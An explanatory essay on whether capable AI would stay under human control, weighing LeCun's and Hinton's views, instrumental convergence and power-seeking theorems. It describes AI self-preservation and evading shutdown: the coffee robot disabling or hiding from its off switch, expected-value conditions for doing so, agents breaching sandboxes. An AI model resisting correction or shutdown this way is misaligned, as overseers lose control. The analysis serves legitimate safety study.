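# Would humans keep control of capable machines that serve them, or would the machines compete with humans for resources?

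## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms of the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what would happen if machines became more capable than people at nearly everything. Some expect the machines to keep working for humans, as software does now. Others think that machines with goals of their own could take the electricity, land and materials that people depend on, and that people might then be unable to stop them. The argument is older than the computer, but the best-known scientists on opposing sides today are Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, which underlies current AI systems. LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, who still calls him a friend.

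### What LeCun and Hinton hold

In 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on social media that humans would remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda, even after AI had overtaken them. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported that he has "no doubt" machines will one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain. He compares this future to an office where the staff are often cleverer than the boss but the boss still decides: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member." He argues, as he had in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which machines never went through.

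His view on resources is less well documented. The Decoder paraphrases him as saying that nobody designs AI to fight for the same resources as humans, and that survival and reproduction are not its primary goals, but his post does not mention resources.

LeCun has not softened since. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was also untroubled by a run of incidents that year, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, on their own. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". Later that month in Seoul, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*,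 he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. That argument about current AI differs from the one about the office and loses force as machines improve. The 2023 claim about the office is bolder and more worth testing, as it concerns machines that have already passed us.

Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gave the best-known short version of the opposing view in a 2024 television interview, which BNN Bloomberg reported in *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). He pointed out that developers already build a kind of self-preservation into chatbots so that they keep working when, for example, a data center has trouble. "As soon as they've got self-interest," he said, "you'll get evolution kicking in." In his example, the slightly more self-interested of two chatbots takes more data centers, gets smarter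 and wins, and humans "will be left in the dust".

Hinton describes machines competing with each other for resources, with humans losing out as bystanders. Concluding that machines would also compete with humans requires the further premise that people need the same resources. People don't need data centers as such, but they may need the power and land that data centers use.

By September 2026 Hinton was also stressing that a machine could become dangerous while pursuing the goal it was given, even without any contest between machines. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying of current systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" and warning that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

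In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent and called the figure a gut feeling. He said LeCun's confidence was extreme, and so was the opposite confidence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

Hinton and LeCun agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both expect machines to become smarter than people. LeCun's post attacks the fallacy that intelligence breeds a lust for power, but Hinton does not argue this. Both also rest their hopes on the machines' goals. LeCun says we will design machines not to want our place. Hinton says the job is to "prevent it ever wanting to" get rid of us, but adds that he doesn't think it is clear we can. So they disagree about whether people can give a machine the goals they intend, and whether those goals would survive competition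 and the machine's own reasoning about how to reach them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), which models humans and AI as two parties dividing resources, groups the positions slightly differently. It places LeCun with those who think AI will stay subordinate however capable it becomes, and Hinton with those who think the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about humans. It also describes a third group, mostly economists, who expect humans to stay needed.

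### Earlier versions of the argument

In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler applied evolution to machines in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that humans would become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would probably treat us well because they would need us to tend them, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler in a 1951 lecture. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a radio talk the same year, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments as a remedy, and said that even if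 this worked, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), shifted the worry from evolution to purposes. He wrote that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, we need to be "quite sure" that we have given it the purpose we really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell built on that sentence in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He argued that the danger comes from machines that are very good at achieving something other than what we want, and dismissed the film image of spontaneously evil machines as "just silly". In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec had described a version of the threat that required neither malice nor malfunction, in which robot-run companies outbid people for the necessities of life.

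### Control, goals, alignment and rival resources

People on both sides use the word "control" loosely, and much of their disagreement comes from this. In this report, humans have control if they can direct what machines do, can correct or stop them, and still make the decisions that shape their society. Humans can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a government might keep a working off switch for a system that runs its hospitals and food supply but never dare to use it.

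A goal is an outcome that a machine reliably acts to bring about. If the system that manages a town's water reroutes the flow when a pump fails, and again when a pipe bursts, it makes sense to treat "keep the taps running" as its goal, because that predicts what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. We can take this stance without deciding whether the water system has subjective experiences. Hinton believes that current chatbots do have them, and most people disagree with him, but the answer to the question about resources doesn't depend on who is right. A machine that buys up the town's electricity leaves the same amount for everyone else whether or not it has experiences. Mohseni understands goals in the same way and needs only the observations that AI behaves as though it were pursuing goals and that these are sometimes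 not the goals its developers had in mind. Researchers have observed both in real systems.

Behavior is an unreliable guide to goals because different goals can produce the same behavior for a long time. A water system that aims for full flow at the taps and one that aims for a good reading on the pressure gauge will look identical until somebody finds a way to fool the gauge.

Alignment is the degree to which a machine's goals give weight to what is good for humans. Mohseni writes it as a number α between 0 and 1:

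machine's payoff = (1 − α) × output of its own goal + α × human payoff

At α = 0 the machine gives humans resources only as payment for something they supply. At α = 1 it has no interests apart from theirs, so there is no conflict. Intermediate values are meaningful only once one has fixed the units of the two payoffs, so "0.9 aligned" means little on its own. Alignment differs from obedience. A machine that does whatever a cruel owner orders is under that owner's control but poorly aligned with everyone else, and a machine that cares a great deal about people could still refuse to let them switch it off.

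A resource is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. A kilowatt-hour and a field are rival, but a recipe or a proof is not, since any number of people and machines can use it at once. Whether an AI's electricity comes out of someone else's supply depends on how much electricity there is. This holds even if, as The Decoder reports LeCun claiming, no engineer designs an AI to fight humans for resources.

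### Four outcomes in one town

Imagine a town in which machines run the power plant, the farms, the clinic and the waterworks, and also draft the budget.

In the outcome LeCun expects, the residents control the machines and live better than they did before the machines arrived. The council tells the machines what to grow and where to build. When it dislikes the result, it changes the instructions or replaces the system without interrupting the electricity supply.

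People could also stay comfortable but lose control. Suppose the council still meets and votes, but no member can follow the budget any more and every amendment makes things worse, so the members have stopped proposing any. Hinton describes a dim chief executive, probably the son of the last one, whose brilliant assistant makes everything work. "He doesn't understand that he's not really in control," Hinton says, though he grants that in some sense the man is, because he still suggests what the company should do. Hinton offers this as the good scenario. It is nearly the same as LeCun's office with its supersmart staff, seen from the assistant's side. The difference is whether the boss, unlike Butler's well-kept horses and dogs, could still judge the work and dismiss the assistant if he had to.

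In the third outcome, the residents make a peaceful deal with the machines and end up worse off than before the machines came. Mohseni's model shows why they might agree to this. Let the residents' welfare from a share x of the town's resources be 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before the machines came, the residents had everything (x = 1) at ordinary productivity (s = 1), which gives about 0.63. Suppose the machines make resources four times as productive. The residents then need only a quarter of the total to be as well off as before, but suppose the machines offer a fifth, which gives 0.55. Suppose also that if the residents refuse, the machines will take land and energy in the scramble that follows, reducing the residents' welfare to half its original level, or 0.32. The residents accept. Both sides prefer the deal to no deal, but the residents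 would have been better off if the machines had never come. The figures are illustrative, but they show that bargaining protects people only from doing worse than they would if talks failed, which can leave them with less than they had at the start. Moravec's scenario, in which humans are outbid, is another example of this outcome.

In open conflict, one side tries to take or destroy what the other depends on, whether or not it hates the other. For example, the residents might cut the cable to the machines' data center, or the machines might lock the residents out of the pumping station.

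Control and welfare are separate questions, so other combinations are possible. The council might keep full control and use the machines to impoverish half the town. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a mere tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. Hinton's phrase "left in the dust" could describe either the bad bargain or the fight, which call for quite different precautions.

### The machines of late 2026

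Real systems don't run towns yet, but they do work as agents. They take a task, plan the steps, write and run programs, and continue for hours without anyone approving each step. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have proved new results in mathematics. LeCun himself said in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software.

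The break-in at Hugging Face is a fair measure of the agents' autonomy, and it lends some support to both sides. If LeCun is right that the agents did what their developers had asked, they broke into another company's systems while obeying instructions, which is close to what Hinton means by a subgoal. If better sandboxes would have stopped them, as LeCun also says, humans still had the means of control and failed to use them. Outside the computer, the machines are far more limited. Asked what would happen if an AI decided to take over, Hinton said it would need people for a while to run the power stations.

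## Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate or survive

LeCun's confidence that machines won't want our place rests on an argument he made in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun asked why an AI would want to take over the world, and answered that it wouldn't. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Intelligence supplies means and not ends. It helps an animal or a machine reach a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else.
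2. In animals, the drives to survive and to dominate came from evolution.
3. Machines did not go through natural selection.
4. So machines will lack these drives unless someone builds them in.

### Clever animals and clever staff

Many people who fear AI agree that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a wish to dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread that fear, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He takes less comfort from this than Zador and LeCun do, because it also means that an intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind.

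LeCun's favorite example is the orangutan, which he says is very clever but has no urge to dominate because it is not a social animal. This is truer of females than of males. On Sumatra, according to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, males with the broad cheek pads called flanges are hostile when they meet, and the locally dominant one can keep a fertile female almost entirely to himself for weeks. The order is looser on Borneo. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* reports that over 15 years of observation, flanged males consistently displaced unflanged ones, but relations among the flanged males kept shifting. The observers saw only 132 hostile encounters between males they could identify, too few to rank them. *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* does rank the males, using observations from 2008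 to 2019. Zador and LeCun had mentioned that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but LeCun tends to leave this out when he uses the example on his own.

The correction barely weakens the first step. Nobody supposes that male orangutans or male Asian elephants are much cleverer than the females, yet in both species the males fight for dominance and the females mostly don't. Something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They also mention that male elephants fight for access to females, which only the strongest will get. Machines have no testosterone, but they could easily end up pursuing something that is also scarce.

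LeCun's other evidence is human. He and Zador wrote that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In posts quoted by Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he applies his example of the boss with cleverer staff to political and military leaders too. Research does find only a weak link between intelligence and leadership. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review that covers four meta-analyses, puts the correlation at around 0.20. If both traits follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two random people would be the stronger leader about 56 percent of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. (These studies measure who leads, and how well, rather than who wants to.)

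So cleverness alone doesn't make people rulers. LeCun also uses the office example to argue that a cleverer subordinate will stay subordinate, but a human subordinate has reasons to cooperate that a machine might lack. An adviser needs the same food, air and peace as the leader, so a plan that ruined the country would usually ruin her too. A machine that ran the farms wouldn't go hungry if the harvest failed. The adviser also lives under the same law as everyone else and can lose her salary, reputation or freedom. LeCun himself said in a 2019 Facebook exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, that laws and the desire for social acceptance give people reasons not to steal. He expects machines to be easier to keep in line because engineers can change their objectives directly, but that argument is separate from the office example.

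The example also assumes that the leader can replace the adviser, which is easy when the next candidate is nearly as good. Staff whom a leader can't replace sometimes take over. The later Merovingian kings of the Franks left the government and the army to officials called mayors of the palace. In 751 one of these mayors, Pippin the Short, deposed the last king and took the crown. LeCun could fairly reply that most officials don't seize power, though most could also be dismissed.

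### Drives without evolution

Evolution very probably did give people their drives. *Whither dominance?* treats dominance as a legacy of primate social life, found in many species, and reports that assertiveness is a reliable trait in at least 24 human cultures. But the argument also requires evolution to be the only source of such drives. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to adaptations such as horns, claws and the ability to fly, and aircraft show that an ability produced by evolution can also arise without it.

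Today's AI could also pick up a wish to dominate or survive from human writing. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Although the model did not evolve, it learns from the writing of people who did, and they wrote a great deal about wanting to live and getting ahead of rivals. Bengio argued in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin that current systems acquire implicit goals in both stages of training.

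*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language-model agents into a simulated world with sources of energy and gave them no explicit goal of surviving. Every model tested showed survival-oriented behavior, but of different kinds. Some put themselves first, some gave up resources for the group, and some favored reproduction even when it left them worse off. The paper suggests that human writing carries survival habits refined by evolution. That seems to me a plausible partial explanation, but the setting could also explain some of the result, since a person given a game about finding energy would probably also play to stay in it.

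*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues instead that the models recombine what humans have written about survival and have no concern of their own. Longer prompts produced more self-preservation language in 10 of the 12 models tested, while prompts that constrained the answer reduced it in most of them. This is evidence against a stable drive, which should not depend on how a question is phrased. But the tests measured what the models wrote, not what they did. A model that imitates a person pleading for her life might also imitate what she would do next, if it had the tools.

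LeCun partly agrees. In an early 2026 post answering Bengio, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text". If he is right, the fact that machines never evolved offers little protection from the ones in use now.

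Someone might still build the drives in, though LeCun thinks this would take deliberate effort. Systems that wanted to take over "would have to be specifically designed to do so", he wrote in a Twitter discussion quoted in *transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*. But developers don't write a language model's goals line by line. They choose the data and the scoring, then find out how the model behaves. Even an explicit objective can be wrong. In the 2019 debate, LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximizing clicks as an example of how people correct such mistakes. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because competent people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two men differ over whether people would always get the chance to make the correction.

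### Ruling, continuing and acting so as to continue

Zador and LeCun conflate three things that can occur separately. A machine might have command over others as a goal, it might have its own survival as a goal, or it might keep itself running only to achieve some other goal. A female orangutan wants to live but not to rule, so the second can occur without the first.

A chess program can act as if it had a drive that it lacks. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with only the rules and the results to go on. It has no drive to protect its queen. It guards her carefully because that is usually a good way to win, and it will sacrifice her when that wins the game.

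The town's waterworks machine could have a reason to resist being switched off even if its only goal were to keep the taps running. If the council planned to switch it off with no substitute ready, the taps would run dry, so the machine would have a reason to lock the council out of the control room. That reason would disappear if the council first installed another system that did the job equally well. The machine would then let the council switch it off, whereas a machine that had its own survival as a goal would still resist. Whether a substitute might solve the problem therefore depends on which kind of machine the council has, but either kind would lock the council out until a substitute was ready.

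*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) interprets the evidence from current models to mean that behavior that looks like self-preservation can appear as a side effect of pursuing a goal, once a system understands its situation and has tools to act with. Such behavior does not show that the system has a survival drive like an animal's.

The evolutionary argument, if it succeeds, gives us reason to doubt that machines will want power or survival for its own sake. They might still seek either as a means to another goal. The argument's first step even makes this possibility harder to dismiss. If intelligence supplies means, and staying in operation is a means to most goals, then a more intelligent machine should be better at finding ways to stay in operation. Russell made this point in 2019 with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

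LeCun had two replies that bear on the distinction. One was that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He thereby accepts that the robot protects itself until then, and a machine that supplies a city's water never finishes its job. His other reply was that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he argued, orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans feed mostly alone on scattered fruit and have little to gain from dominating each other, so their indifference is weak evidence of how strongly an animal pursues a subgoal that would help it. Money is a better test, because people did not evolve a drive for banknotes, which are useful only for what they buy, yet people work, lie and occasionally kill for them.

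Orangutans also show that a species can lose its habitat to another that has no wish to dominate it. Companies cleared the orangutans' forests because they wanted the land for palm oil.

### Where LeCun stands in 2026

LeCun has kept his conclusion but now bases it more on design than on evolution. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview for the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss machines that outdo scientists, and neither mentions drives to survive or dominate. LeCun expects such machines to work as research assistants, and says that "we will still be their boss" even if they are better than us at solving individual problems. He reasons that people use these tools to help themselves, so people will keep telling them what to work on. He doesn't explain what would keep people in charge, only why they would want to be.

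LeCun compares the relationship between people and capable machines to that between a PhD adviser and a student, except that the student is supposed to become autonomous. He later says that gifted researchers produce breakthroughs when they are given a lot of freedom and left alone. James Manyika, a Google executive, asks whether people should eventually treat the best AI systems the same way. LeCun answers that this would make sense only if the field had already found its main ideas, which he denies. He does not address who would be in charge once it had found them.

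LeCun wants to build machines that plan. Someone specifies a desired state of the world, and the machine uses its model of how the world works to search for a sequence of actions that leads there. In his post answering Bengio, he said such systems should be able to "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them" while obeying safety guardrails. Bengio proposes starting from a predictor with no goals at all, just as a weather model forecasts rain without trying to bring it about. LeCun's design is more likely than Bengio's to find that staying switched on is useful, so its safety depends heavily on the guardrails. LeCun had earlier made a similar promise about engineering, that assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate", as Harrison Dupré reported.

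His public remarks this autumn fit the same pattern. He told Forlini that the year's incidents with rogue agents were "totally preventable". According to 박, he argued in Seoul that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and dominate humanity. He also said there that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He had made the same comparison less optimistically in the 2019 debate, recalling that early jetliners lost wings. Engineers could study those crashes and improve the next aircraft. The comparison is reassuring only if people could still study and correct a machine more capable than they are after an early failure.

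## Survival and resources as means to other goals

A machine could have a reason to stop people from correcting it even if its only goal were to win at chess. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this case at a conference in 2008. According to his own account of the talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he told the audience that even a chess robot could do harm.

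A chess robot that cares only about winning future games has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win while unplugged. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, as Self-Aware Systems' talk *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out. Nobody has to program these aims into the robot. In the paper on which the talk was based, *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro also wrote that almost all such systems would protect their goals from modification, though he discussed some exceptions.

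Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on this thesis, lists the five means he named: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

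Bostrom goes from a means being useful to agents pursuing it, which is a large step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that people can pursue a means without doing everything possible to get more of it, as he likes being paid monthly but has no wish to rule the world. To show that machines endanger humanity, one has to argue that they would seek so much power that people permanently lost theirs.

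### The coffee robot

Russell's coffee robot shows that a machine pursues a useful means when the expected gain exceeds any penalty. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a 5 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it can disable the switch without penalty, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected value is 1. It therefore disables the switch unless its designers penalize this by more than 0.05.

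In general, the robot disables the switch when

p × V > c

where p is the chance that someone would otherwise switch it off before it finishes, V is the value it would then lose, and c is everything that disabling the switch costs it, including penalties and risks. Fear of death appears nowhere in this formula.

In Russell's own, grimmer version, the robot has a button that switches off the human. He says the robot will necessarily press it if there is any chance, "however small", that the human would switch the robot off. This is correct, but only because pressing the button has no downside for the robot (c = 0), so any positive probability p of being switched off is enough.

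### LeCun's and Zador's replies

LeCun gave five replies to Russell in the 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Each is easier to understand if the reader identifies which part of the formula it changes.

He is right that the robot's self-preservation ends with the delivery, because V then falls to zero, but a longer job makes V much larger. Suppose the robot brings one coffee every morning for a year, with the same 5 percent risk each day and no restart after a shutdown. It delivers about 19 coffees on average before someone turns it off, or 365 if it disables the switch. The penalty needed to deter it therefore rises from 0.05 to about 346.

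LeCun also said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. A safeguard term is a penalty, so it raises c. It works if the designers have estimated the other quantities well. A penalty of 0.06 stops the robot that fetches a single coffee at a 5 percent risk, but not the same robot at a 10 percent risk. An enormous penalty would keep the robot from ever touching the switch, but it might still hide from the person who wants to press it, or talk her out of pressing it, because nobody thought to penalize that. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell their machines before they have finished trying to do so.

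LeCun's third reply was that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine behaved badly. Adding this to Russell's model lets people change the robot's objective as well as switch it off. But a robot that values only the amount of coffee delivered loses as much if an engineer reprograms it to bring tea as if she switches it off, so it has the same reason to stop her from doing either.

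Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this part of the thesis in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting any goal it has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but the robot decides before the change, while it still has the coffee goal, whether to let the engineer in. If it maximizes expected coffee at that point, it will keep her out.

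LeCun's other two replies concern the risks to the robot. He said that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. He also said that a second machine built only to neutralize the first would win every time, given similar computing resources. Zador similarly argued that killing people is a bad plan for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because people would retaliate.

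These are good replies to Russell's "however small". Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of catching the robot and stopping it for good if it tries to disable the switch. It can then expect 0.90 from trying and 0.95 from not trying, so it leaves the switch alone. But the deterrent weakens as the machine improves. A robot skilled enough to reduce its chance of being caught to 2 percent can expect 0.98 from trying, so it will try. LeCun's defender machines also need as much computing power as the machine they guard against, and computing power is among the first things Omohundro expects a machine to acquire.

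Russell called the idea of armed protector robots "frankly terrifying". Bengio, who was moderating, took him to mean that the protectors could also have the wrong goals, and would be armed. LeCun answered that the protectors would resemble police more than soldiers, with authority only over other machines.

Zador also argued that an omnipotent robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is something we are trying to avoid too. Zador may well be right that such a robot probably wouldn't kill anyone, but people would lose control of it either way.

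All of this changes the numbers or moves within the model. LeCun also denied that the model applies to real machines, on two grounds. One was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to that objective. That was a fair description in 2019, but it fits poorly with today's agents, which change their approach when something fails. Experiments can test whether these agents also protect themselves.

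LeCun also objected that Russell's argument matters only in "a fantasy world" whose people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives without safeguards. This was their main disagreement. Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought everyone accepted. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful, badly designed and impossible to modify. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing the problem, and that Russell was not. Russell's mathematics was right, but its implications for a real machine depend on p, V and c, which nobody in the exchange estimated.

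### Counting goals

Russell chose his robot's goal, so he could calculate what it would do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what a machine would do if its goal were unknown. They were responding partly to the suggestion, which they attributed to Zador and LeCun among others, that people worry about machines seeking power because they treat machines as if they were human.

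Suppose a machine can end up permanently in one of four states: shut down, or working in a library, a laboratory or a garden. We don't know how its goal ranks them. If each state is equally likely to rank first, there is a one-in-four chance that shutdown does, and a three-in-four chance that the machine has a reason to avoid it.

The theorem doesn't require every goal to be equally likely. Suppose a goal gives the four states the values 10, 7, 3 and 1. Those values can be arranged among the states in 24 ways, of which 6 give shutdown the highest value and 18 give it to another state. Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for environments with many steps, where "most goals" means most rearrangements of any starting goal. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player with a ghost just to the left can end the game by going left or keep thousands of possibilities open by going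 another way. Staying alive is better under most goals, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

The result about shutdown applies to machines that optimize their average reward over an indefinitely long run. The advantage of keeping options open can disappear for a machine that looks only one step ahead, because nothing after that step affects its choice.

The count also doesn't measure how much a machine would give up to keep its options. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine with one end state available can expect 0.5, and a machine that can choose between two can expect about 0.67. With a hundred to choose from, it can expect 0.99, and one more would add only about 0.0001. A machine with almost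 any goal would have reason to prefer the extra option, but few goals would make it worth fighting over.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that sufficiently farsighted machines would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They also assumed that machines choose perfectly. Trained systems rarely do, but Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to apply to those systems too.

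### Objections to the counting

Thorstad's sharpest objection to the theorem is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. In a simple version based on the example above, suppose there are 97 ways of being shut down, which differ only in the color of a light on the casing, alongside the library, the laboratory and the garden. By the same count, 97 percent of goals would be best served by being shut down, yet nobody would believe that colored lights had made the machine safe. But if we may ignore the 97 versions because they hardly differ, we need some idea of what the machine cares about before we start counting, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

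Thorstad also denies that rearranged goals tell us much about a real agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favor a crime. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and developers don't assign a machine's goals at random either. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, he complained that the theorems leave out designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make.

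The objection seems right, so the three quarters in the small case is not the probability that a real machine will resist shutdown. It doesn't undermine the coffee robot example, though, because that robot's goal isn't drawn at random, and no number of pleasant dreams would produce any coffee.

Thorstad's confidence that training will produce decent goals is harder to share. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But the refusal is evidence only of what the model writes. He also describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad regards this as the mistake of a very simple system, but training had also turned a means into a goal, and the same could happen with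 survival or resources.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he allows a machine to care about its actions as well as their outcomes. For example, it might dislike disabling switches, or prefer not to interrupt its calculation of pi to turn people into computers. If its desires are random in this wider sense and it faces a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either.

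A machine with random desires is more likely to pass up a prize when it will have more choices later. Suppose it can take a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. It will pass up the first prize about four times in five, because it will probably prefer one of the other four. Gallow concludes that random desires favor having more choices later, keeping one's current desires and leaving less to chance, but he finds no general bias toward survival or resources.

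On survival, he imagines a machine that can either stay safely alive and make no further choices, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it lives. A bias toward further choices makes it play. The example proves that this bias is distinct from a bias toward survival, but it is odd because the safe option ends the machine's choices, just as death would. In most real jobs, such as running a waterworks, a machine can keep making choices only while it is on, so a bias toward further choices would also be a bias toward staying on.

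Gallow's case on resources is stronger. A machine whose goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to acquire computers. Gallow himself could use a billion dollars, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results, including gambles. A destroyed machine has no influence on what happens next. A surviving one could usually get the same outcome by doing nothing, and it has other options too, so it has at least as much power. Tarsney also proves that if a position widens an agent's range in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all will choose it and accept some small risk to get it.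 He thinks money, energy and computing power come close to widening an agent's range in this way, though he admits to idealizing.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which option offers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a machine can choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others with a sixth each. A machine that is content with three of the four outcomes prefers the first power, because ruling out the bad outcome makes it certain to be content, while the second power gives it only a five-in-six chance. A machine that wants only one outcome prefers the second power, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. We therefore can't predict the choice without knowing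 something about the machine's goal.

Tarsney thinks this matters less if a machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything would help it achieve almost any goal. Even then, he says, such power may not be worth seeking if the machine would have to give up or risk a lot to get it, or if its prospects are already very good. In a world of many powerful agents, where none could expect to gain near-absolute power, he thinks we might learn relatively little from the thesis.

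He also notes that one person's power need not reduce another's. In a group of friends who accept whatever pizza toppings any of them suggests, each has complete power over the pizza. They conflict only if they want different toppings and stop giving in. So even a machine that reliably sought power would not necessarily take any from humans.

A final way to strengthen the thesis is to assume more about how people treat machines. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who think that aligning powerful AI will be difficult, grant that the force of the argument is still under investigation, but suggest that it would be stronger if people constantly destroyed AI systems and replaced them with better ones. In the coffee example, this would raise p, the chance that the robot is switched off. If p rises from 5 to 60 percent, the robot gains twelve times as much by disabling the switch.

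### Goals that make the argument strong

The case for expecting a machine to protect itself is strongest when its goal is open-ended and long-lasting. An open-ended goal, such as keeping a town's taps running, is never finished, so shutdown would always interfere with it. If the goal is also long-lasting, small risks add up. A one-in-a-thousand chance of shutdown each day becomes a 97 percent chance over ten years. The machine must also take those ten years into account when it decides what to do. If it considers only the current day, it gains almost nothing by disabling its off switch.

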